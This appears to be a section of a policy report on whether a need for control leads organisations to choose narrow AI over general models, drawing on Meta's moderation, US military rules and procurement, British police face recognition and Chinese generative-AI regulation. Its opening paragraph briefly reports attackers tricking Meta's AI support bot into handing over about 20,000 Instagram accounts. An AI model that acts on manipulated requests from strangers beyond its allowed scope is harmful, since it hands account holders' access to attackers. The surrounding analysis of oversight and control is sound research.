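The most obvious loss of control happened outside moderation, when hackers got into about 20,000 Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's AI support bot, as Hutchinson recounts. Neither a classifier nor a language model that only labels posts could have made this mistake, because neither can give anyone access to an account. The bot was dangerous because it took requests from strangers and could act on them. Meta could have prevented the break-ins by removing the bot's ability to act, without replacing the model.

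### The switch from Gemini to Muse Spark

Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and support, but it recently told staff to switch to Muse Spark, its own general-purpose model. The switch lets Meta stop depending on a competitor while still using a general model, much as training Qwen did for Coinbase's researchers. Control may not have been the motive, since Meta would also want to save money and use its own product.

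Replacing a language model that applies every rule can change decisions under all of them at once, whereas a new nudity classifier affects only decisions about nudity. The switch would therefore require Meta to repeat its tests for each rule, and ideally for each language, before relying on results obtained with Gemini.

### What the Oversight Board wants

The Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to review its moderation decisions independently, welcomed the plan in March, with reservations. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, hope that language models will wrongly remove fewer posts, explain decisions better and spare reviewers some of the worst material. But they warn that AI systems still have trouble with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and that failures in a crisis could be disastrous.

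The Board asks Meta to audit the models regularly on their actual performance, to publish the results of its tests, including deliberate attempts to make the systems fail, and to accept independent oversight whether people or AI make the decisions. It wants better evidence about general models and doesn't ask Meta to keep narrow classifiers. The Board exists to hold Meta to account, so its requests are one place where a demand for narrow AI should appear if the need for control naturally led to it.

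The Oversight Board hasn't yet reached a view on which approach works better. In October, its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) invited public comment on how language models compare with existing classifiers and human reviewers. The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system, so its eventual report could contain the comparison that Meta's published tests lack.

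### Changing a rule in a day

One clear advantage of general models for control is that people can change what the models enforce by editing a written policy. In March Meta announced that it would remove content about QAnon, a conspiracy movement, and Antifa, a loose anti-fascist movement, when the content also shows signs of a threat. To teach a classifier this rule, a platform would have to collect posts that mention either movement, have people label the threatening ones, retrain the classifier, choose a cutoff score and check that its other decisions haven't got worse, which could easily take weeks. With a language model that reads the policy, staff can add a sentence, test it on a set of posts and put it into use the same day. If it goes wrong, they can restore the old wording just as quickly.

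A general model's advantage is larger on a platform that operates in many languages. A classifier generally needs examples, or at least tests, in each language, while a general model can apply one written rule in all the languages it has learned. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, and that its previous systems covered around 80 languages. These figures describe which languages the systems can attempt and don't measure how well they do in them.

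Several things reduce the advantage in practice. A model trained on past decisions, as Meta's have been, may keep applying the old rule after someone edits the text. Even without such training, a model may misread the new wording, as Jev did when it followed a category's name instead of its definition. Quick changes are also risky, because a badly worded sentence can affect millions of posts before anyone notices. Retraining a classifier takes weeks, which at least gives people time to find such problems.

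If a classifier removes too many harmless posts, an operator can raise the cutoff score within minutes. Changing the cutoff affects how much the platform removes, but it can't introduce a new distinction, such as the one between discussing QAnon and threatening someone in its name. General models therefore offer better control over what a rule covers, though classifiers offer finer control over how strictly the platform enforces it.

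Being able to change rules quickly doesn't guarantee a quick response to events. Meta had said the new systems would help it respond faster, yet violent and graphic content rose on both platforms in the first half of 2026. On Facebook, it rose from about 0.15% of views to 0.20%. Meta attributes the rise to real-world events. The rise might have been larger with the older systems, so the figures don't show that the language models failed.

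### Consistency and audit

A classifier with fixed settings always gives the same post the same score, so an auditor can rerun last year's posts and see what the system would have done. Language models are less consistent, as the repeated requests to Jev showed. At Jev's rate, a million reviews would include 27,000 changed decisions. Keeping a fixed copy of the model would help, and Meta could do this more easily with Muse Spark than with Gemini.

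A language model can also explain why it removed a post, while a classifier gives only a score. The explanation helps a user appeal, but, as Relins and Birks warn, an auditor can't rely on it. A better way to check either kind of system is to have people judge a random sample of its decisions and count the mistakes. Meta tests its models against its most experienced reviewers. But as reviewers handle fewer cases, they produce fewer decisions that Meta can use to train and test models, so it will have to pay for more human judgements solely to check the models.

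Older moderation systems can also go wrong suddenly. In late 2025, a bug at Meta more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for what the company calls a very brief period. Meta doesn't say which system was at fault, but a faulty classifier that screens every post could have this effect. Whichever kind of model a platform uses, it needs monitoring to catch such a fault quickly and a way to undo changes.

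The EU's large public database of moderation decisions doesn't show whether platforms prefer narrow or general AI. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms send the European Commission a statement of reasons when they remove or restrict content. Each statement records whether software detected the content and whether the decision was fully, partly or not at all automated. Decisions made by fingerprint matching, a classifier or a language model can all be labelled "fully automated". Researchers can use the database to track how much platforms automate, but they would need it to record the type of model to see whether general models are replacing narrow ones.

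Platforms' own statistics have the same gap. TikTok said in August 2025 that automation took down more than 85% of the content it removed for breaking its rules. Meta is therefore not the only platform to use automation on this scale, but TikTok's figure combines every kind of automated system.

### How far cost explains the choice

The shift could save Meta billions of dollars a year, according to the *Financial Times*, whose sources link the shift to the company's heavy spending on AI. Meta denies that cost is the reason and says it wants better moderation. The saving is plausible. If a reviewer costs $10 an hour and handles 100 posts in that time, each review costs 10 cents, while GPT-6 Luna could label a short post for less than a hundredth of a cent.

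Cost therefore probably explains much of Meta's decision to replace people. But more classifiers would have been even cheaper to run than language models, so Meta seems to have chosen language models mainly for their ability. The older classifiers handled satire and changing slang poorly, so automating the remaining reviews required something better at judging context. General models also save money on labelled examples, because a new classifier for each rule and language would need a lot of them.

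Meta may care less about control than a bank does, so its choices are only moderate evidence about organisations that put control first. Still, it has to answer to regulators, advertisers and the Oversight Board, and it treats some decisions as too serious for AI to make alone. It says that people will still decide final appeals over disabled accounts and make reports to the police, so for its most serious decisions it meets the need for control by relying on people rather than a narrower model.

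## Defence: narrow weapons functions and general models for staff work

Mistakes by weapons can kill, so if a need for control draws organisations to narrow AI, armed forces should feel that need strongly. The US military seems to rely on narrow systems to aim and guide its weapons, and its rules make weapons with narrow tasks easier to approve. But in 2026 it also deployed general-purpose models widely in its intelligence and office work. After a dispute with one supplier, it switched to other general-purpose models.

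| Function | Usual kind of system | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising targets and guiding weapons | Narrow: radar processing, image recognition, guidance software | What to attack, or when to switch on a defensive weapon |
| Intelligence analysis and planning | Image-recognition models alongside language models | Which findings to trust and which plan to follow |
| Office work | General-purpose chatbots | Whether to use the draft |

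Control isn't the only possible reason for the first row. Guidance software has to react in a fraction of a second, run on a small computer inside the weapon, and keep working when the enemy jams the radio. These requirements would rule out most large language models even if the military didn't care about control. The military's rules for its weapons are therefore better evidence of what it wants than the weapons themselves.

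### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone activates it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a category as broad as "any tank of this model".

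Both kinds of weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise this judgement in advance by deciding where to use a weapon, for how long and against what, so a person doesn't have to approve every shot. In Breaking Defense (2023), an official explained that the directive only sets requirements and doesn't prohibit any particular weapon.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. The officials have to verify, among other things, that:

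- the weapon can finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and will otherwise break off or ask the operator;
- testers have tried it in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts to it;
- engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour;
- operators can easily understand its controls and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

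These conditions cover all five parts of controllability: specifying, predicting, checking, correcting and stopping. The banking guidance and the moderation rules both cover far less.

Some of the conditions are easier to meet with a narrow system. Testers have to describe a weapon's operating states, which might include searching, tracking and firing. If engineers change how the weapon moves between states, testers may have to repeat operational tests on the whole system. Describing and retesting the states is feasible when a weapon has only a handful of them. A language model that plans in free text has no comparable list of states, although engineers could let its output trigger only a few fixed actions. The directive also calls for technology and data sources that the relevant staff can understand and audit, which is difficult with a model trained on much of the internet.

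The rules also reduce the value of generality. A weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change substantially from those the officials approved. Suppose the army has approval for a drone that finds tanks in open desert, and wants it to find rocket launchers in a city. A general vision model might need only new instructions, while a narrow one would need new training. But either drone would need new tests and approvals, so the army couldn't switch it to new targets in a day, the way Meta can change a moderation rule.

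### A defensive gun with a narrow task

The main exemption from the senior approvals is for autonomous weapons that defend a crewed ship, vehicle or base against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one at a time. An operator must be able to intervene, and the weapon may target only equipment, not people.

The directive names no weapons, but the US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that is a ship's last defence against incoming missiles, fits this description. In automatic mode, it finds, tracks and fires at approaching objects without anyone approving each target. The exemption wouldn't cover a similar gun meant to select and shoot people on a beach.

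Phalanx is highly autonomous but has almost no generality. The rules allow it that autonomy because its task is so limited, much as trading firms let conventional programs place orders but don't let AI decide trades on its own. Its easier approval is some of the best evidence that demand for control can favour narrow systems, because that approval depends on the weapon's purpose, not its cost or accuracy.

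Still, the exemption depends on how the military intends to use a weapon, so it would apply equally to a general model restricted to shooting down missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior approvals when there is an urgent military need.

Even a narrow weapon's reliability is hard to establish. By the 3/*n* rule, 100 live trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below about 3%, and live missile trials are expensive. Simulations can supply many more trials, and the directive requires testers to use such automated tools whenever feasible. But a simulation includes only the countermeasures its designers thought of, and an enemy has a strong incentive to find others.

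### The pending update

The rules may change soon. In June 2026 President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no updated text seems to be public. Congress may also change the rules. A Senate panel approved its own provisions on AI and autonomous weapons over the summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

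One question for the update is what counts as a weapon. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive has detailed testing protocols for guided missiles and drones, but none specific to newer AI. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the "kill chain", the software that connects finding a target with striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. The current directive doesn't apply to autonomous systems that aren't weapon systems, so a language model that helps choose a target may face much lighter tests than the missile used to strike it.

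### How Maven combines two kinds of model

The best-known example of such software is the Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform that US forces use in many targeting operations. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to get technology firms to speed up its use of AI for finding targets. Toh and Mullins write in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026) that the platform has supported strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. Palantir, a data analytics company, owns the platform and licenses it to the military.

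The platform combines data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web. Image-recognition models mark objects in pictures. The project's suppliers have included Microsoft, Amazon and the computer-vision specialist Clarifai. Large language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others are among the tools that turn the data into recommendations and strategies for targeting.

Suppose an image-recognition model marks what looks like a missile launcher in a drone picture. A language model could then search earlier reports about the site, summarise them, and draft several options for a strike. An officer reads the summary and decides what to do.

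The narrow part of this process is much easier to check than the general part. Testers can count the image-recognition model's mistakes, but the summary can mislead by omission, as a summary of witness statements can. It might, for example, leave out a report that families are sheltering next door. Even a perfect image-recognition model wouldn't correct that omission, so Relins and Birks seem right here to treat the whole chain as general-purpose.

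Maven shows that a strong need for control didn't keep general models out of work that leads directly to the use of force. It doesn't show the military choosing general models over narrow ones for the same task, because language models can't easily replace Maven's image recognition, and image recognition can't do the language models' job at all. A person still approves the target, so here, too, the military gets much of its control by limiting autonomy.

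### General models for three million people

General models have spread most widely in office work. In December 2025 the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give commercial AI models to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model on the platform. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

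All three have clearance for sensitive but unclassified data. The Pentagon intends its version of ChatGPT for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Staff can also set up custom versions, which are general models restricted to repeated jobs such as filling in travel forms.

Much of the use is far less restricted. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official with access to GenAI.mil says, "I'll use it for anything I can," and describes turning away staff who haven't run their work through AI at least once. Under the department's ethical principles, its AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested within them. Such open-ended use is hard to reconcile with those principles, because nobody can test a chatbot on everything that 3 million people might ask it to do.

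Another official told Vincent that GenAI.mil lacked an API, the programming access that lets other software call a model. The official also couldn't build agents on the platform or use it inside an email inbox. At home, with a paid Claude subscription, the official could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems.

That is one anonymous person's estimate, and its claim about agents may not have applied to everyone. In July the GenAI.mil task force had trained sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents, according to a Navy photo caption. Perhaps some units had access to tools that others lacked, or the training covered only simple assistants.

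The features seem to be missing because the rollout is unfinished, rather than because the department wants to limit autonomy as banks do with their agents. The official thought the department aimed to add them eventually, and the Pentagon said that ChatGPT would gain more features over time. Their absence is therefore weak evidence of a demand for control.

A newer project could provide a better test. In October the Pentagon launched a pilot to manage classified information with AI, blaming outdated procedures for "dysfunction" (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). Classifying a document means assigning it to one of a few levels of secrecy, and the department has decades of past decisions to use as training data, so a narrow classifier would have a good chance of beating a general model. If the department still uses a general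 model, the reason can't be a lack of suitable narrow systems.

### A demand for control alongside a demand for frontier models

President Trump's June memo contains perhaps the clearest statement by any large organisation of what it wants from AI. It requires the military and intelligence agencies to ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. This definition is close to the one used in this report, but it leaves out specifying and predicting.

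The same memo tells agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available "without delay" and to change procurement so they can quickly bring them in from several vendors. Agencies should choose AI optimised for its intended use, which leaves room for narrow systems, and they may customise or build their own where commercial products don't suit. But the White House evidently saw no conflict between wanting controllable AI and wanting the most capable general models.

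A government can ask for two incompatible things. The memo also calls for research into making AI more controllable and for a test range for national security uses, which suggests that officials don't think the problem is solved. But the memo explicitly calls for controllability and shows no sign of a preference for narrow systems, which is some evidence that demand for controllability isn't pushing the government toward them.

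### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). They were the first models of their kind on its classified networks. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited what the appeals court later described as "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

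Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its account of the main events from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

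The department responded by moving the work to other general models rather than to narrow systems. In September its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved from Anthropic to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month. The work on Maven had moved months earlier. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both.

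Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of one's view of the dispute. One reason he gave was that the leading company changes monthly or even weekly. So the department wants several suppliers partly for control and partly to have the most capable model at any time.

Replacing Claude was harder than these statements suggest. The 180 days ran out on 2 September, and when Michael spoke about a week later, a tenth of the work had still not moved. In late October, Toh and Mullins thought it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. But here too, the Pentagon was trying to replace one general model with another.

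### Where the court cases stand

The government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. A judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked one designation in March and struck it down as retaliation in August (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim".

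On 25 September a federal appeals court panel in Washington upheld the government's other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its information systems was a national security risk. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the court had not decided by 20 November. On that date, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that all of the court's judges would probably rehear the case.

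The courts are deciding whether the government may exclude Anthropic in this way. A final ruling for either side wouldn't show whether Claude is harder to control than a narrow system or than ChatGPT.

### Control over a supplier and control over a model

The department might have feared that Claude would behave unpredictably, or that Anthropic would limit what the military could do with it. A narrow system might help with unpredictable behaviour, but it wouldn't stop a supplier from setting conditions on its use.

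Nearly all the public evidence points to concern about suppliers. Michael said the Pentagon needed to use software for all lawful purposes "in an unconstrained way". The June memo tells agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system that the military depends on, block its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. These conditions apply to companies, whether their systems are narrow or general.

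Statements by the government's lawyers fit this reading. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a note from the law firm Wiley, the lawyers told the California court that the designation in that case would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for the department's national security systems. If the department had mainly feared the model's behaviour, code for those systems should have been one of its biggest concerns. But the lawyers had a motive to make the designation sound limited, and they added that the department could forbid such use in other ways.

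If a supplier can change a model while soldiers are using it, a military that lacks control over the supplier also lacks control over the model. In April the D.C. Circuit appeals court asked the parties whether and how Anthropic could affect its models' functioning before or after delivery to the department. Running a fixed copy would prevent changes after delivery, though the supplier could still refuse to provide updates or object to a use.

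Narrow systems have the same supplier problem, as Project Maven shows. Google, the project's main industry partner, worked mostly on image recognition for drone footage. It withdrew in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested. They objected to what the military might do with the technology, which is much the same reason the Pentagon later lost Anthropic. Palantir took over Google's contract, as OpenAI and others later took over from Anthropic.

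Having several suppliers can even make the models harder to control. Suppose the department wants to show that a model makes a serious error in no more than 1 in 1,000 summaries, and its staff can agree on what counts as serious. That takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. Three models would take 9,000, and the department would have to repeat 3,000 of them whenever a supplier replaced its model. If it switches models every time another company takes the lead, it will often be using one that it has barely tested. For weapons, Directive 3000.09 guards against this by requiring new tests after changes. The department seems much more willing to use barely tested models for analysis and office work.

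Neither Anthropic's position nor the Pentagon's had much to do with how general the model was. Anthropic wanted to prohibit the use of its model in fully autonomous weapons and for surveillance of Americans, but would have let the military use it for almost everything else. The Pentagon wanted no prohibitions beyond the law. Its refusal to rule out fully autonomous weapons is evidence against the idea that a need for control has led it to use only narrow AI in weapons, though it doesn't prove that the Pentagon plans to put a language model in charge of one.

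### What officials and secret programmes leave out

Much of this evidence comes from people with something to gain. Michael praised the replacements for Claude while his department was fighting Anthropic in court, and gave no measurements. The officials who described GenAI.mil were anonymous and spoke only about their own work. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own technical capacity, so they have reason to stress how much it now depends on companies.

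The 90% figure is also hard to interpret, because the classified "workload" could mean users, requests or separate systems. The figure describes work that moved off Anthropic's models and doesn't include narrow systems that never used them. The military could be running many more image-recognition models than language models on its classified networks, and outsiders wouldn't know.

Secrecy probably makes general models look more dominant than they are. The Pentagon announces new chatbots in press releases because it wants its staff to use them, but it has little reason to publicise the software that recognises a tank or guides a missile. Secrecy could also cause the opposite error, because the military would probably keep quiet if it were testing general models inside weapons.

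There is even less evidence from other militaries. The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't require European armed forces to disclose how they choose between narrow and general AI. Constantin points out that a European company that objected to a military use could rely only on its contract. The supplier problem could therefore arise in Europe too, but that isn't evidence of how a European military would respond.

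The Pentagon may be a poor guide to other militaries. It could replace Claude with other frontier models because several American companies wanted its business. A smaller country might have to depend on a single foreign supplier unless it ran an open-weight general model on its own computers. Narrow systems would give it the same independence only for tasks where it had enough data and specialists to build them.

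## Surveillance and policing: recognition systems and language models

Armies keep most of their narrow systems secret, but British police publish test results for their face recognition systems. These systems only compare pictures of faces, so they are one of the clearest examples of narrow AI in government. The published record shows how much control such a system can give the police and how much of that control they choose to use.

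### How a score becomes a match

Face-recognition software turns each picture of a face into a list of numbers and gives any two lists a similarity score. The operator sets a threshold, and the software reports only pairs that score above it. Lowering the threshold finds more real matches but also produces more false matches between different people who look alike.

UK police use such software, supplied by the company Cognitec, to search about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the algorithm. The test, reported in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), used photos of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images. The person searched for was in the database in 3,513 searches and absent in 3,914.

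| Threshold | People missed, per 1,000 searches for someone in the database | Wrong matches, per 1,000 searches for someone not in it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 81 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 26 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 326 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 finds another seven people in every hundred but produces a wrong match in about one search in 37. Lowering it further to 0.70 finds less than one more person in a hundred, and a third of the searches that should return no match return one.

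The rate of wrong matches varies widely by race and sex. At a match threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women who weren't in the database returned a wrong match 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for white women. Comparable error rates would be harder to measure for a language model.

The test photos were mostly sharp, unlike many pictures from doorbells and security cameras. The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the test one, so each search has many more chances to turn up a lookalike. Wrong matches are therefore probably much more common in real searches at the same threshold.

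### Why police reversed a higher threshold

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the threshold enough to greatly reduce it. They reversed the decision a month later, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Forces had complained that they were getting fewer leads, since the share of searches returning a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is about 10,500 fewer searches with a potential match. Some of the lost leads were surely wrong matches, but the documents don't show how many.

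The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, won't disclose the threshold police currently use. According to its summary, the software at that setting finds a person who is in the database more than 99% of the time. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that rate at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower.

This episode counts somewhat against the claim that organisations prefer narrow AI because it gives them more control. The police could measure their system's errors and reduce them by changing one setting, but they chose to get more leads instead. Still, they could see the trade-off, and outsiders could later use exact numbers to criticise their choice.

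### Live cameras

In live face recognition, cameras scan passers-by and compare their faces with a watchlist. Thirteen of the 43 police forces in England and Wales used it in March 2026, according to POST, the UK Parliament's research office for science and technology. Forces can control errors by adjusting the size of the watchlist as well as the threshold for declaring a match.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) shows how the match threshold and the watchlist size together affect false alerts. At a threshold of 55 (each company has its own scale), the software recognised 89% of the people it should have. At that threshold, the laboratory expects a false alert for about 1 in 5,700 passers-by with a watchlist of 18,000 faces, and 1 in 57,000 with a watchlist of 1,800. Police guidance suggests staying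 below 1 in 1,000. At a threshold of 50 with the longer list, the overall rate would be 1 in 1,900, but the rate for Black women would be about 1 in 375, so the laboratory judged that combination inequitable. The shorter list brought the rate for Black women within the guidance.

Live face recognition appears to perform very well on the street by the measure police prefer, the number of false alerts per face scanned. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests in London between September 2024 and September 2025, with ten false alerts from more than three million faces scanned. Allowing for chance, these figures support an upper limit of roughly 1 false alert per 175,000 faces. Language models that summarise witness statements have no comparable record.

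Small deployments provide much less evidence. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, a government log, lists 2,038 faces scanned over three days at Holyhead, with no alerts. By the 3/*n* rule, this shows only that false alerts are rarer than about 1 in 680 faces, which isn't enough to demonstrate compliance with the guidance.

The error rate also depends heavily on the denominator. A five-month trial in Western Australia scanned 1.38 million faces and led to 122 arrests, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report. Police put the error rate at 0.00065%, or nine false alerts among all the faces scanned. Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026) points out that there were only 292 alerts, so 3.08% of them were wrong. An officer deciding whether to stop someone needs the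 second figure. Neither figure covers wanted people who walked past unrecognised, because nobody knows how many there were.

Eight of London's ten false alerts involved Black people. The force wrote in its report on the deployments that the imbalance was not statistically significant, and it stressed that the sample was small, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If half were, eight or more of the ten false alerts would involve Black people by chance about 5% of the time. If a quarter were, this would happen about once in 2,400 times.

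### When officers trust the match too much

Under the rules, a match from the national database counts as intelligence, not evidence. A trained operator and an investigator must both review the images, and police must corroborate the match before acting on it. These requirements limit the autonomy of a system that is already narrow.

Police don't always follow them. In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales found that some investigators didn't know a match wasn't evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Others uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes how police in Jacksonville, Florida, made wrongful arrests after treating possible matches as sufficient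 grounds. Measuring a system's error rate well does little good if officers treat its matches as proof.

A court has ruled that London's use of live face recognition is lawful, but the rules are still changing. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises a specific law and an independent body with power to enforce standards. In *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), the data protection regulator (the ICO) wants every police force to test routinely for bias.

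### Searching video by description

Newer tools let an officer search hours of video by typing a description, such as "white van with a ladder on the roof". The model behind such a tool is trained on huge numbers of captioned pictures to convert a picture and a matching description into similar lists of numbers. The tool then ranks the footage by its similarity to the officer's description. Flock Safety, which sells licence-plate cameras to US police, offers this kind of search, and the Chinese camera maker Hikvision sells recorders that include it.

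These tools are general models restricted to ranking pictures, but they accept almost any description. A police force could test a narrow vehicle classifier on each of ten colours and learn how often it is wrong. To test the description search equally well, the force would need separate tests for ladders, bumper stickers, limps and everything else officers might type. No public test of these products seems nearly as thorough as the National Physical Laboratory's tests of face recognition.

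The Home Office intends its new law to cover "similar technologies" and to support emerging surveillance tools, so the law may apply to some of these searches. Rules written only for biometrics might not cover a search for clothing, even though a detailed enough description can pick out one person in a crowd.

### Drafting police reports

The best-studied use of a general model in policing is Draft One, from Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras. A language model turns audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report, which the officer must check and complete.

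Axon advertises large time savings from Draft One. A preregistered randomised trial by Adams, Barter and colleagues, *No Man's Hand* (2024), found that officers wrote no faster with it. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped it after three months, according to the digital rights group EFF, because reviewing the drafts used up much of the time saved. The ACLU of Oregon, a civil liberties group that campaigns on the subject, cites an evaluation of a different tool that added 18.5 minutes per incident.

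These results fit Relins and Birks's argument that a police force can't get the full time savings if it reviews the reports properly. They also show that a demand for control can reduce the use of a general model without increasing the use of a narrow one. Anchorage gave time as its reason for dropping the model, but officers spent much of that time checking its reports. No narrow classifier can write reports, so the officers went back to writing their own.

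There is less evidence on quality. Axon had 24 outside experts judge reports without knowing which ones Draft One had helped to write. According to Axon's *Draft One*, the AI-assisted reports were better on terminology and coherence and about equal on completeness, neutrality and objectivity. A report can do well on terminology and coherence and still be false, and a sound recording can't capture what the officer only saw.

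A second difficulty, according to EFF, is that Draft One keeps no record of which words the AI wrote, so nobody can later tell whether officers corrected the drafts or simply approved them. Since January 2026, California law has required police to disclose on a report that AI helped write it, and to keep the first draft as long as the final version. The law makes the general model easier to check and still allows police to use it.

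### Summarising intelligence

Police also use general models to summarise intelligence and sort incoming reports. Relins and Birks note that individual officers drive adoption as much as official programmes do. A force may therefore not know how many of its officers have pasted case notes into a chatbot, and it can't specify or check a use it doesn't know about.

The few tests so far have had discouraging results. *Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making* (2026) used more than 8,000 official Korean police documents to build a test of commercial language models, and the models' answers fell well short of what police work requires. The test measures whether a model knows and applies police procedure, so it is weak evidence of whether a model's summary of intelligence leaves out something important.

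Official guidance mostly asks for expert evaluation before use and human review afterwards. Relins and Birks think neither works for general models, so they call for a pause, which UK policy has not adopted. British police therefore face detailed numerical expectations for face recognition and much vaguer ones for language-model summaries. Banks face a similar imbalance under the American guidance on model risk.

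### China as a separate test

Authoritarian governments want to watch and control the population, and they also want to be sure that an AI model won't say anything they forbid. A chatbot that can discuss any subject seems poorly suited to the second aim, so if any government insisted on narrow AI, we would expect it to be China's.

China has promoted general models and regulated their output. In August 2025 its State Council set a target of more than 70% adoption for AI agents and similar applications by 2027. The country's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require output to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites people to subvert the state. A service offered to the public that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before release. By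 March 2025, 346 services had registered.

*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), a technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, sets out how to test a generative AI model's output. The developer writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, the first group of which concerns political content. Reviewers check the answers to at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions. A national standard based on the document took effect in November 2025.

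The developer also needs a set of questions that the model *should* answer, including some about China's political system and history. The model may refuse at most 5% of the set. Without this rule, the safest product would refuse to discuss politics. The government evidently wants a general model that gives approved answers, and it accepts some risk to get one.

The rules allow a surprisingly high failure rate. A model that gives 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions passes, although this shows with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 12%. The rules partly compensate by requiring developers to screen their training data, maintain a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, and use classifiers to catch bad content. The result is a restricted general model with narrow filters around it.

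The restrictions change what people can learn from the models. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) compares Chinese and foreign models' answers to the same questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused more often, and their answers tended to be shorter and less accurate. Some of the difference may come from training data that censors had already filtered, rather than from later restrictions.

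### Language models that monitor and censor

China's street surveillance relies heavily on narrow systems, such as face and licence-plate recognition. For text, there is growing evidence of general models.

In March 2025 *TechCrunch* described a leaked dataset of 133,000 items prepared for a language model to sort. The instructions told the model to flag posts on sensitive subjects, giving the highest priority to topics such as pollution, food safety scandals, financial fraud and labour disputes. Political satire and Taiwan were also targets. This is a general model with a fixed task, much like Meta's moderation models. It has the same advantage over keyword lists, since it can recognise a complaint that uses an old proverb instead of a banned word.

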